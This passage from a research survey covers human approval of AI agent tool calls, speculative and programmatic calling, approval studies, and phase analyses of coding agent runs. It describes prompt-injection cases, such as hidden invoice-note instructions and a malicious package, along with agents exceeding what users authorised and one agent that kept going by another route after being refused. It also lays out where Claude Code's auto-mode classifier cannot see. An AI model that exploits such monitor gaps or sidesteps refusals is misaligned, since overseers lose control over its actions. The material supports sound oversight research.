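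In an ordinary tool call, the system waits for permission before running the tool, and the model then waits for the result. Several newer designs remove one of these waits or use a single wait for many actions.

| Arrangement | Does the model wait for the result? | Can the developer's program refuse a call before it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | Yes | Yes |
| Tool on the provider's servers | Yes | Usually not |
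| Parallel calls | Yes, once for the whole group | Yes, one by one |
| Asynchronous call | No | Yes |
| Calls inside a program | Only for the program's final output | Yes, if the developer's program runs the tool |
| Speculative call | No | Only by checking the guess |

When the provider runs the tool, the developer normally can't check a proposed call before it is executed. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a long series of searches may stop partway and return control to the developer, but this happens because the turn has run for a long time, regardless of how risky the next search is. Developers can set limits in advance, such as a list of permitted websites or a maximum number of searches. These limits automate the permission, because a person chooses the rule once and sees the individual calls afterwards.

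The one exception is when Claude calls a provider's tool and one of the developer's tools together. Anthropic then returns both calls before running its own, so the developer sees the web request before it happens, but only as a side effect of how the system handles mixed groups of calls. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* describes a more deliberate check, in which Letta's agent platform can hold a call to a tool on its own servers until a person approves it. Tools on the developer's side don't need this setting because they already wait for the developer's program to run them.

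When a model requests several calls in one turn, there is still a gap between proposal and execution, but the model makes several decisions before it. By default, OpenAI's models may request several functions in one turn, though a developer can limit them to one at most. The harness can still accept one call in a group and refuse another, but the model has written all of them without seeing any of their results. This matters more when the calls form a sequence. Anthropic's *Tool reference* says that several calls to control a computer or browser in one turn form a batch for the developer to run in order. If the batch is a click, some typing and a second click, the model chose the second click before it could see what the first one did.

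Asynchronous calls let a tool call wait for approval without making the model wait too. According to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, GPT-6 Astra and later models can carry on with other work while the developer's program runs the tool. A clerk could then take ten minutes to review a refund without holding up the rest of the agent's work. The risk is that the agent continues as if the refund will be approved. OpenAI suggests a separate waiting tool, which the model calls when its next step depends on a missing result, but the model has to recognise that dependence itself.

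### Five calls in one program

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting them one at a time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. Separate calls would need 20 rounds with the model and fill its context with expense records. A single script can look up all 20 employees and return only the names of those who overspent. On a test with 75 project-management tools, programmatic calling cut the billed input by about 38% with no loss of accuracy.

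Suppose the shop's agent handles order 4417 this way and writes:

```
charges = list_charges(order=4417)
first, second = charges[0], charges[1]
if first.amount == second.amount:
    refund(charge=second.id, amount=second.amount)
    add_note(order=4417, text="Duplicate charge refunded")
    email_customer(order=4417, text="We have refunded you.")
    close_complaint(order=4417)
```

The script contains five tool calls. If the clerk approves it as one unit, the approval comes before the first call, when nobody has looked up the charges. The clerk therefore approves a rule for making a refund without seeing which charge the agent will refund or how much money will move. Either the whole script runs or none of it does. With a separate approval for each call, the clerk could stop the script at any of six points, from before the first call to after the last, and would see "charge B, $62.00" before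 the refund.

With a single approval, the shop also can't set the level of automation separately for each stage. The first line acquires information, the comparison analyses it, the `if` makes the decision, and the remaining calls carry it out. The shop can no longer let the lookup run automatically while holding the refund for approval.

The script has an advantage over a written thought because its condition controls the refund, whereas a thought may have little effect on the call that follows it. A clerk who knows that the shop bills each parcel separately could see from the script that equal amounts don't prove a duplicate, which would be harder to see from a bare request to refund charge B. But the clerk has to be able to read code, and most scripts are longer than seven lines.

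Anthropic and OpenAI both run the generated code on their own machines, but when the code reaches one of the developer's tools, it pauses and sends the call to the developer's program. The developer can therefore approve these calls individually instead of approving the whole script. The shop could run `list_charges` at once and hold `refund` for the clerk. The model wrote the script beforehand and normally receives only the final output, so it can't revise the refund call during the pause if the list of charges contains something unexpected.

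When the clerk refuses an ordinary call, the developer can add a message explaining the refusal to the model. But while a program is running, Anthropic accepts only tool results, which go to the code. The script above ignores the result of `refund`, so it might email the customer about a refund that the clerk had refused. The clerk also has only about four minutes to decide before the code stops waiting, after which the model typically tries the call again.

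OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends ordinary calls for anything that changes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". It suggests using programs for stages with a predictable flow, such as combining inventory and demand figures, then making a separate call for any change to the inventory. Following this advice would split the refund script after its first line.

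Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has changed how it handles approval in generated code. An earlier version of its documentation, *Codemode*, says that generated programs can't use tools that need approval. The newer version, *How Code Mode works*, says they can, with the check restored for each call. When a script reaches such a tool, the system records the proposed action, shows it to a person and stops the script. If the person approves, the script starts again from the top. Calls that already ran return their recorded results without running again, and then the approved call runs. OpenClaw, another agent harness, also applies its approval policy to each call inside generated code.

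Cloudflare's method lets a person take hours to answer, but the script then continues with old information. If a colleague refunded charge B in the meantime, the recorded list of charges would not show it. Refusing a call ends the script without undoing the calls that already ran. A clerk who spots the mistake only when the email to the customer comes up for approval can stop the email, but the refund has already gone through. Cloudflare's separate rollback function works only for tools whose developers have written a way to reverse their effects.

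### Calls that run before the model has chosen them

Speculative calls save time by removing the gap between a proposed call and its execution. Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, propose a method in which a small, fast model guesses the next tool call while the main model is still writing. The harness runs the guessed call immediately and keeps the result. If the main model then generates the same call, its result is ready or the call is already running. Otherwise, the harness discards the result and runs the main model's call.

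Let *G* be the time the main model takes to write a call, *T* the time the tool takes, *g* the time the small model takes to guess, and α the share of correct guesses. The average time per call falls from *G* + *T* to

α · max(*G*, *g* + *T*) + (1 − α)(*G* + *T*).

If the main model and the tool each take 10 seconds, a guess takes 1 second, and 80% of guesses are right, the average time falls from 20 seconds to 12.8. The method can save at most the shorter of the two waits, so it can never make an agent twice as fast. Nichols and colleagues restrict it to tools that take few resources to run and don't depend on or change any stored data, such as web search, because a wrong guess with any other tool would need undoing.

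*ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets the guess from the main model itself. When Qwen3-32B writes the first token of its reasoning, the harness starts a second copy of the request and forces that copy to write a tool call straight away. If the copy's confidence is high enough, the harness runs the call. In turns where the guess was right, the result was typically ready with 86% of the turn's writing time left.

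ETA then ends the reasoning early, but only when the result has arrived, three guesses in a row agree with the call already run, and a further test indicates that the model would now call some tool. The model still writes the final call, using the shortened reasoning. On 155 airline and retail tasks, this took 25% less time than the best earlier method. The agents took 52.7% of the reference actions, against 50.7% before, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the maze experiments, where the second half of the reasoning mostly confirmed a move the model already favoured.

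The early guesses have a serious weakness from a supervisor's point of view, because a copy that has to name a tool will name one even when the right response is an ordinary reply to the customer. The confidence threshold for running a guess let through 93.4% of the turns that ended in a tool call, but also 87.4% of those that didn't. Mitra and colleagues never show the agent the result of a wrong guess, so the guess can't mislead it. But the outside service has still received the call, and the text the agent reads contains no record of it. For tools that change data, ETA saves a snapshot and restores it afterwards, which works for a test database but can't undo a sent email.

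In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small model runs ahead and executes several calls, which the harness can accept into the agent's history without the large model ever choosing them. On a set of telecom support tasks, this cut the delay by 18.59% with no loss in the success score. A person who reviews the large model's proposals would never see those calls among them.

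A harness can avoid running risky actions speculatively by applying its permission rules to the guessed call as well as the final one. Searches that need no approval could then start early, while a refund would wait until the model had finished writing the call and the clerk had answered.

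## Approval studies: what people do when asked before each tool call

The harness can hold a refund until a clerk accepts or refuses it. That pause is useful only if the clerk tends to refuse improper refunds and accept the rest. Several recent experiments tested this judgement by showing people a mix of ordinary tool calls and harmful or unwanted ones, then counting how many they approved.

### What the prompt leaves out

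An approval prompt asks a person to accept or refuse a proposed call before it runs. It usually shows the call and little of the analysis behind it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right. The call is wrong because the file contains raw rows and the user allowed only totals, but the prompt doesn't show the file's contents or the user's original instruction.

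Sometimes a person can't judge a command even with its full text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use the command `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project, the Makefile, specifies what "clean" deletes. In one example project it removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and its history. The prompt would be identical in both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompts had shown commands without their effects on files. It also found that in 80 of the 290 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

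### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In its newer auto mode, a classifier (a second model that labels each call safe or unsafe) makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

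The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

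Anthropic published usage data with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

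Anthropic also compared harm in real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

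This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

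### One dangerous call in a hundred

Suppose a session has 100 prompts and exactly one is for a dangerous call. Under manual approval, that call runs 86.4% of the time at the testers' average refusal rate, and about 95% of the time if it comes in the second half of the session. With the classifier in auto mode, it runs 11% of the time.

A person who approves 97% of prompts refuses three of the 100 in this session. On average, only 0.136 of those three refusals are of the dangerous call, so about 21 in every 22 refusals are of other calls. This estimate is rough because it combines the testers' catch rate with customers' approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 of these 100 prompts, so a 97% approval rate alone can't show that many users click without reading, as Anthropic suggests it does. The swapped commands are much better evidence because the right response to them was clearly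 to refuse.

The classifier also blocks some harmless calls. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block about four calls in every ten sessions of this length. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

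### What the classifier reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the earlier version. File reads and searches run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier. It first decides whether to block the call with a single yes-or-no token, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is yes, it reasons about the same input at length and decides again.

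The classifier's input is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, including its reasoning, because it might persuade the classifier that a bad call was safe. It also removes all tool results, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tested other inputs on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

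The classifier can therefore usefully check the agent's decision without seeing the agent's analysis. It does a small analysis of its own, comparing the call with what the user authorised. The agent's analysis and decision are still merged inside one model, but that doesn't matter for this kind of mistake, because the call and the request together contain enough information to judge it. DeReAct's critic, by contrast, also reads the proposer's thought.

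The same design leaves the classifier unable to detect errors in the agent's analysis. If a similar classifier checked the refund for order 4417, it would receive the customer's refund request and the call to refund charge B, which match. It would not receive the list of charges, let alone the missing shipment records. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a search result or made it up.

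The earlier version missed 17% of the 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has since given the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is about to go to a public site. These facts restore a little of the missing analysis without relying on the agent's own account. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

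### Would fewer prompts help?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this study to justify a new default setting. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps but asks for more independent confirmation of the security claims. One claim is that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the permission checks off, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

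The testers also had less at stake than a developer would because they weren't protecting their own code, and nothing suggested that a prompt might be dangerous. Approval fatigue, which comes from answering many prompts, can explain the fall from 17% to 5%. It doesn't explain as well why the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

People seem to catch far more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are attacks. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them. Players also refused many harmless commands, including a routine command to clear build output, which they refused 45% of the time. The game and Anthropic's study differ in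 their commands, participants and time limits, so the gap between 66.3% and 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of expectation alone.

In an independent experiment, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied which calls needed approval for 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group received ten prompts, because a model had allowed eight of the necessary actions in advance. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

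| Who determined which actions needed approval | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; all actions did | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Removing eight harmless prompts did not raise the share of unrequested actions that people blocked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out fatigue in a session of 100. The rules worked badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The difference between the rule-writers and the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake. Most people in every group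 were happy for the assistant to call the airport about a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found an advantage in asking users to check more than once but not at every step. Forty-eight people monitored agents and fixed their mistakes, checking either only at the end or also at intermediate points chosen by a formula to minimise total time. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. In an earlier pilot, one person said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job alone. However, the participants were looking for ordinary errors, which are much more common than dangerous commands.

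*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety with a model of a reviewer who tires. Each unnecessary prompt uses attention that a dangerous one may need, so asking about everything is less safe than asking about a well-chosen part. A simple version shows how this works. If a filter passes on a share *s* of the dangerous calls, and a reviewer who receives *n* prompts refuses a dangerous one with probability *r*(*n*), then together they stop

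*s* · *r*(*n*).

If Anthropic's testers are the reviewers, asking about all 100 calls gives *s* = 1 and an average *r* of perhaps 11%, halfway between the early and late rates. A filter that cut the prompts to ten and kept 90% of the dangerous calls would give 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. The improvement is small because the early rate was already low.

### Approval habits at work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, suggests that developers treat approving actions as a separate task from checking code. It found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less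 closely when asked for approval. So did people who knew of a security problem involving agents. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, though it may still arise because heavy users hear about more problems and see more prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's results suggest that people may read requests carefully less often than they say.

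Showing the agent's reasoning may not solve this, since 42% of respondents sometimes skipped it or stopped reading early because of time, fatigue or too much text. In the browser game, players could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that a command called `npm run analyze` would send data to an outside server. They still approved it 64.7% of the time, more often than any other threat.

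A refusal can also fail to change the outcome. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The person couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusal. A prompt to approve a single call gives the user no way to rule out a whole approach.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined habits over several months in a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to public projects. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure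 of code quality, so the agents may have improved. Experienced Claude Code users may also be changing how they supervise, since they auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more.

### Putting the analysis back

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer harmful calls when the prompt shows more of what led to the call. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different prompt. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

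| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

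The last design shows the user's original restriction word for word and describes what the action would do, with links to the steps that support the description. In the invoice example, the user would see that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. A separate monitor records these facts, so the description doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either design.

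People therefore made very different decisions about the same tool call at the same boundary, depending on what they saw. This is good evidence that the testers' 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human review. But half the requests in this study were harmful, far more than in ordinary work, and better prompts take longer to review. At the median speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the best design. Few people would spend an extra half hour per session looking for one bad call.

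For the refund, such a prompt could show that the agent had looked up only the charges, but the clerk would still have to notice that the agent had not checked the shipment.

Another way to save attention is to make each approval cover a clearly limited set of later calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers choices such as allowing searches only inside one project folder. An ordinary "always allow" would let the same tool search the user's whole home directory. The 16 participants granted limited lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones through an ordinary prompt. In a separate test on recorded tool calls, the system let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond an earlier permission. The user study was small, and it measured which permissions people chose, not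 whether they caught dangerous calls.

### Running the command first

Automated approvers also struggle when the text of a command hides its effect. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests. The download command looks like ordinary setup, but it runs a program that steals data.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this problem on 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. With six approval systems, including auto mode, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks. The tests ran auto mode with other companies' models, so these figures don't give the miss rate of Anthropic's classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Yan notes that automated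 approval missed some actions that went too far.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command before anyone approves it, in a container that can be restored to its earlier state. Caper records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, then gives a short report to a separate model. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the container and tells the agent why. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage, and the system wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

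This changes the order of the stages. The command runs first to give the approver information, and its effects last only if Caper keeps the result. The experiment used only a model as approver, but a person could read the same report. The method works for changes inside the container, and Caper disables outside network access because it can't reverse anything sent outside it. A shop could test a change to its website this way, but not a refund, because the trial run would already have moved the money.

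## Recorded runs and interruption studies: boundaries across an episode

An approval prompt covers one step, but a stage boundary might be easier to find over a whole episode. An agent could gather information first, then make changes, and finally check them. A person could let it investigate freely and step in once, before the first change. Researchers have looked for such phases mainly in records of agents that fix software bugs, where runs are long and automatic tests show whether the fix worked.

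### Phases in three software agents

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 2,822 steps from 120 runs, 40 chosen at random from each of RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten of each agent's runs were successful. They sorted the actions into eight categories: exploring files, locating the faulty code, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring and explaining. Some tools always belonged to one category. One author labelled the remaining actions by hand and discussed unclear cases with others. The researchers left out the actions that fitted no category, about 8% of the total.

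These categories don't correspond exactly to the four stages of automation. Exploring and searching acquire information, and explaining is analysis. Generating a fix combines decision and action, while running a test is an action that produces new information. Each step also involves a small decision, such as which file to read, so a phase is a stretch of a run in which one kind of work dominates.

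| Agent | Average steps | Early in the run | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 34 | Fixing and testing make up half of the first 20% | Fixing and testing make up 70% of the rest |
| OpenHands | 29 | Exploring and searching make up half of the first 20% | Reproducing, fixing and testing make up 75% of the last 20% |
| AutoCodeRover | 6 | Searching, locating and explaining fill the first half | Locating (30%) and fixing (20%) are prominent in the second half |

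OpenHands moves most clearly from investigating code to changing it. RepairAgent tries fixes almost from the start, and AutoCodeRover stops after applying a patch without testing it. These proportions are averages over many runs, so we can't tell from them where a boundary falls within any one run. The same gradual shift could come from runs that each switch abruptly at different times, or from runs that mix all the activities throughout.

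Bouzenia and Pradel measured "divergence", where an action doesn't follow naturally from the one before, such as searching the code after trying a patch. It occurred in 18% to 24% of pairs of consecutive actions, depending on the agent. This is their nearest measure to a count of returns to an earlier phase, which they didn't make. But it includes moves forward, such as going from locating a bug to proposing a fix, and it may miss a sensible return, such as rereading the code after a failed test.

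The researchers also compared each thought with the action that followed it. The two did not match in 1.4% of RepairAgent's steps, 3.2% of OpenHands's and 3.7% of AutoCodeRover's. In one mismatch, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

Mismatches appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and in one of its ten successful ones. Run length explains part of this difference, because failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful runs averaged 22. At the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per step, a 40-step run would contain at least one mismatch about 27% of the time.

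The low mismatch rates mean that a supervisor who reads a thought can usually tell roughly what the agent will do next. They don't show that the thought caused the action, which the text-editing experiments tested more directly. The agents used older models (RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5), so the rates may be different now.

### Returning to an earlier phase

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,000 runs, in which SWE-agent and OpenHands each attempted 500 bugs with four different models. They used fixed rules to label most tool calls as localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V), and grouped neighbouring calls with the same label into one phase. If an agent reads the code, edits it, reads more, edits again and runs a test, its run is written as LPLPV.

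A run that went through the three phases once would have a length of three. The average length was 8.39, so agents returned to an earlier phase an average of at least five times per run. Some very long runs raise the average, including one with 188 phase changes.

An agent can return to an earlier phase and still succeed. Successful runs with Claude Sonnet 4 often followed the pattern LPVLV, in which the agent read more code after testing and then tested again. Unsuccessful runs more often alternated between patching and testing. Almost all successful runs ended in validation, while unsuccessful ones frequently ended with the agent still reading or editing.

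The labelling rules produce some of this order, because they count running a test as localization before the first edit and as validation afterwards. The agents' instructions also told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and test the result. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that studies of recorded runs can't separate a model's habits from the rules of the program around it. Agents can skip a phase despite such instructions. In one example from *From Plan to Action* (2026), the agent reads for three steps, edits on the fourth and submits its patch, skipping both reproduction and validation.

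Researchers also divide runs differently. Suppose an agent writes a script that reproduces a bug before it has changed any code. Its phase depends on the study (the last two rows are from newer work):

| Study | Number of labels | Label for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel | 8 | Reproduce |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | Localization |
| Gupta and colleagues | 4 | Explore |
| *Beyond Resolution Rates* | 13 | Validation |

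*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) assigns its labels with fixed text-matching rules. A rule like "ask me before validation starts" would stop the same agent in different places depending on the labelling scheme. But all four schemes have a category for changing the program's own code, and the harness can usually detect such a change from the tool and the file path. The first such edit is therefore a more dependable place for a person to step in than the start of any other phase.

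Liu and colleagues also tested a monitor that used phases to intervene while the agent ran. It labelled each step, sent the agent a message if it seemed stuck, and blocked attempts to submit a patch without validation. They tried it on 86 cases in which SWE-agent had run into trouble every time. With the monitor, 94.1% of the runs were free of the listed problems, and the share of bugs solved rose by 11.9% on average. The rise in bugs solved is better evidence, because the monitor enforced some of the same rules that defined a problem. A harness can therefore enforce a boundary between phases and improve the outcome, although here a program intervened rather than a person.

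### Phases in runs by current models

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the tool calls by phase, and the main phases were exploring, localizing, implementing and verifying.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of bugs on SWE-bench Verified, but went through these phases on different schedules. Opus started running the project's own tests in the second half of its runs and used them heavily towards the end. Gemini tested throughout with scripts it wrote itself and ran the project's tests only near the end.

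Gupta and colleagues also measured how far the code was from a correct fix at each point. They compared the agent's changes with a collection of patches that had passed the tests, and took the closest one:

*D*(*t*) = 1 − (changed lines the agent has reproduced) / (changed lines in the correct patch).

Backtracking is the distance from the best point that the run has already reached:

*B*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) − min over *s* ≤ *t* of *D*(*s*).

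Suppose a correct patch changes eight lines. After the agent has made four of the changes, *D* is 0.5. If it then undoes two, *D* rises to 0.75 and *B* is 0.25.

Average backtracking was low for both models, peaking at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. Agents may often go back to reading, as Liu and colleagues found with earlier models, while rarely undoing correct code.

Opus wrote its patch in a single edit in 70% of runs, and Gemini did so in 77%. In those runs, a person reviewing that edit would see the whole change, but most of these bugs need only a small change to one file. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark with larger repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol typically got halfway to a correct patch 41% of the way through its run, and Grok 4.7 got there 69% of the way through, although they solved the same share of tasks. A review at a fixed point, such as halfway through the run, would come after Sol had done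 much of its work but before Grok had done most of its own.

The end of the useful work is also hard to locate, because an agent's final message can come after it. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents keep verifying, exploring and editing after they have produced a correct patch, and that some of those runs still end in failure.

*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) defines phases by the agent's ideas instead of its tools. A phase begins when the agent adopts a new hypothesis it can check, and includes all the reading, commands and edits that follow from it. In the refund example, moving from "charge B is a duplicate" to "the order went out in two parcels" would start a new phase even if both hypotheses led to the same kind of lookup. This boundary could be more useful to a supervisor because it marks a change in the analysis. But the agent declares the boundaries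 itself, and the method is meant to divide runs into training units, so the paper doesn't show whether a person could rely on these boundaries.

### Do people agree on when to step in?

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three annotators to mark where someone should have intervened in one recorded run. Over 56 actions, a Claude agent struggled for a long time before fixing a bug in astropy, an astronomy software package. Each annotator worked alone with the same written instructions, which said that interventions should be rare. They could recommend that the agent pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it didn't understand.

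The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The table compares the number of actions that both annotators in each pair flagged with the number expected if they had placed their flags at random.

| Annotators | Actions both flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 |

Modgil summarised the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

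α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ = 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874 = 0.047.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance, and 0.667 is a common minimum for reliable labels. Agreement on the type of intervention was also poor, with the highest score, 0.226, for "reflect" and a score below chance for "clarify". One annotator had initially marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification and had to start again with a clearer explanation of the task.

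One run and three annotators are too few to show how much supervisors disagree in general. The annotators also read a recording and had no responsibility for the result. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so it may not have needed any intervention, and nobody tested whether intervening at a flagged action would have helped. The study does show that clear instructions aren't enough to make people choose the same moments.

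Language models were no more dependable. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.4-mini never recommended an intervention. GPT-5.4 recommended reflection on 32% of the actions when it was given the whole run up to that point. In two tests with the same setup, Claude recommended reflection 6 times in the first and 13 times in the second.

### Risk of failure and benefit of intervening

Supervisors may also disagree because a run can look bad even when no intervention would help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk that an agent will fail from the benefit of intervening. In its main setting, ALFWorld, a controller can let the agent continue, hand the task to a more capable helper, or quit.

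Suppose two agents each have time for five more moves, and each has an 82% chance of failing. Agent A is next to the object it needs but keeps picking up the wrong one, so a helper would probably succeed. Agent B is too far from its object for a helper to do any better. Zhang and colleagues score success as 1, failure as −1 and quitting as 0. They subtract 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for a handover. (The chances of success below are made up for illustration.)

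| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent continues | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of success if the helper takes over | 90% | 18% |
| Expected score if the agent continues | −0.69 | −0.69 |
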